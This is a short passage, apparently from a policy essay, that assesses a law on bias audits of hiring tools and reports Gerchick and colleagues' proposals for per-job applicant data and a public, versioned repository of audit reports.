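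This defence is convincing on the arithmetic. The law's main weaknesses lie in the data, and legislators could fix many of them without making the standard vague. They could require figures for each job, calculated from the employer's own applicants at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that the enforcement agency run a public repository that keeps every old report and lists a version number for each tool, so that employers could no longer replace an embarrassing audit unnoticed.
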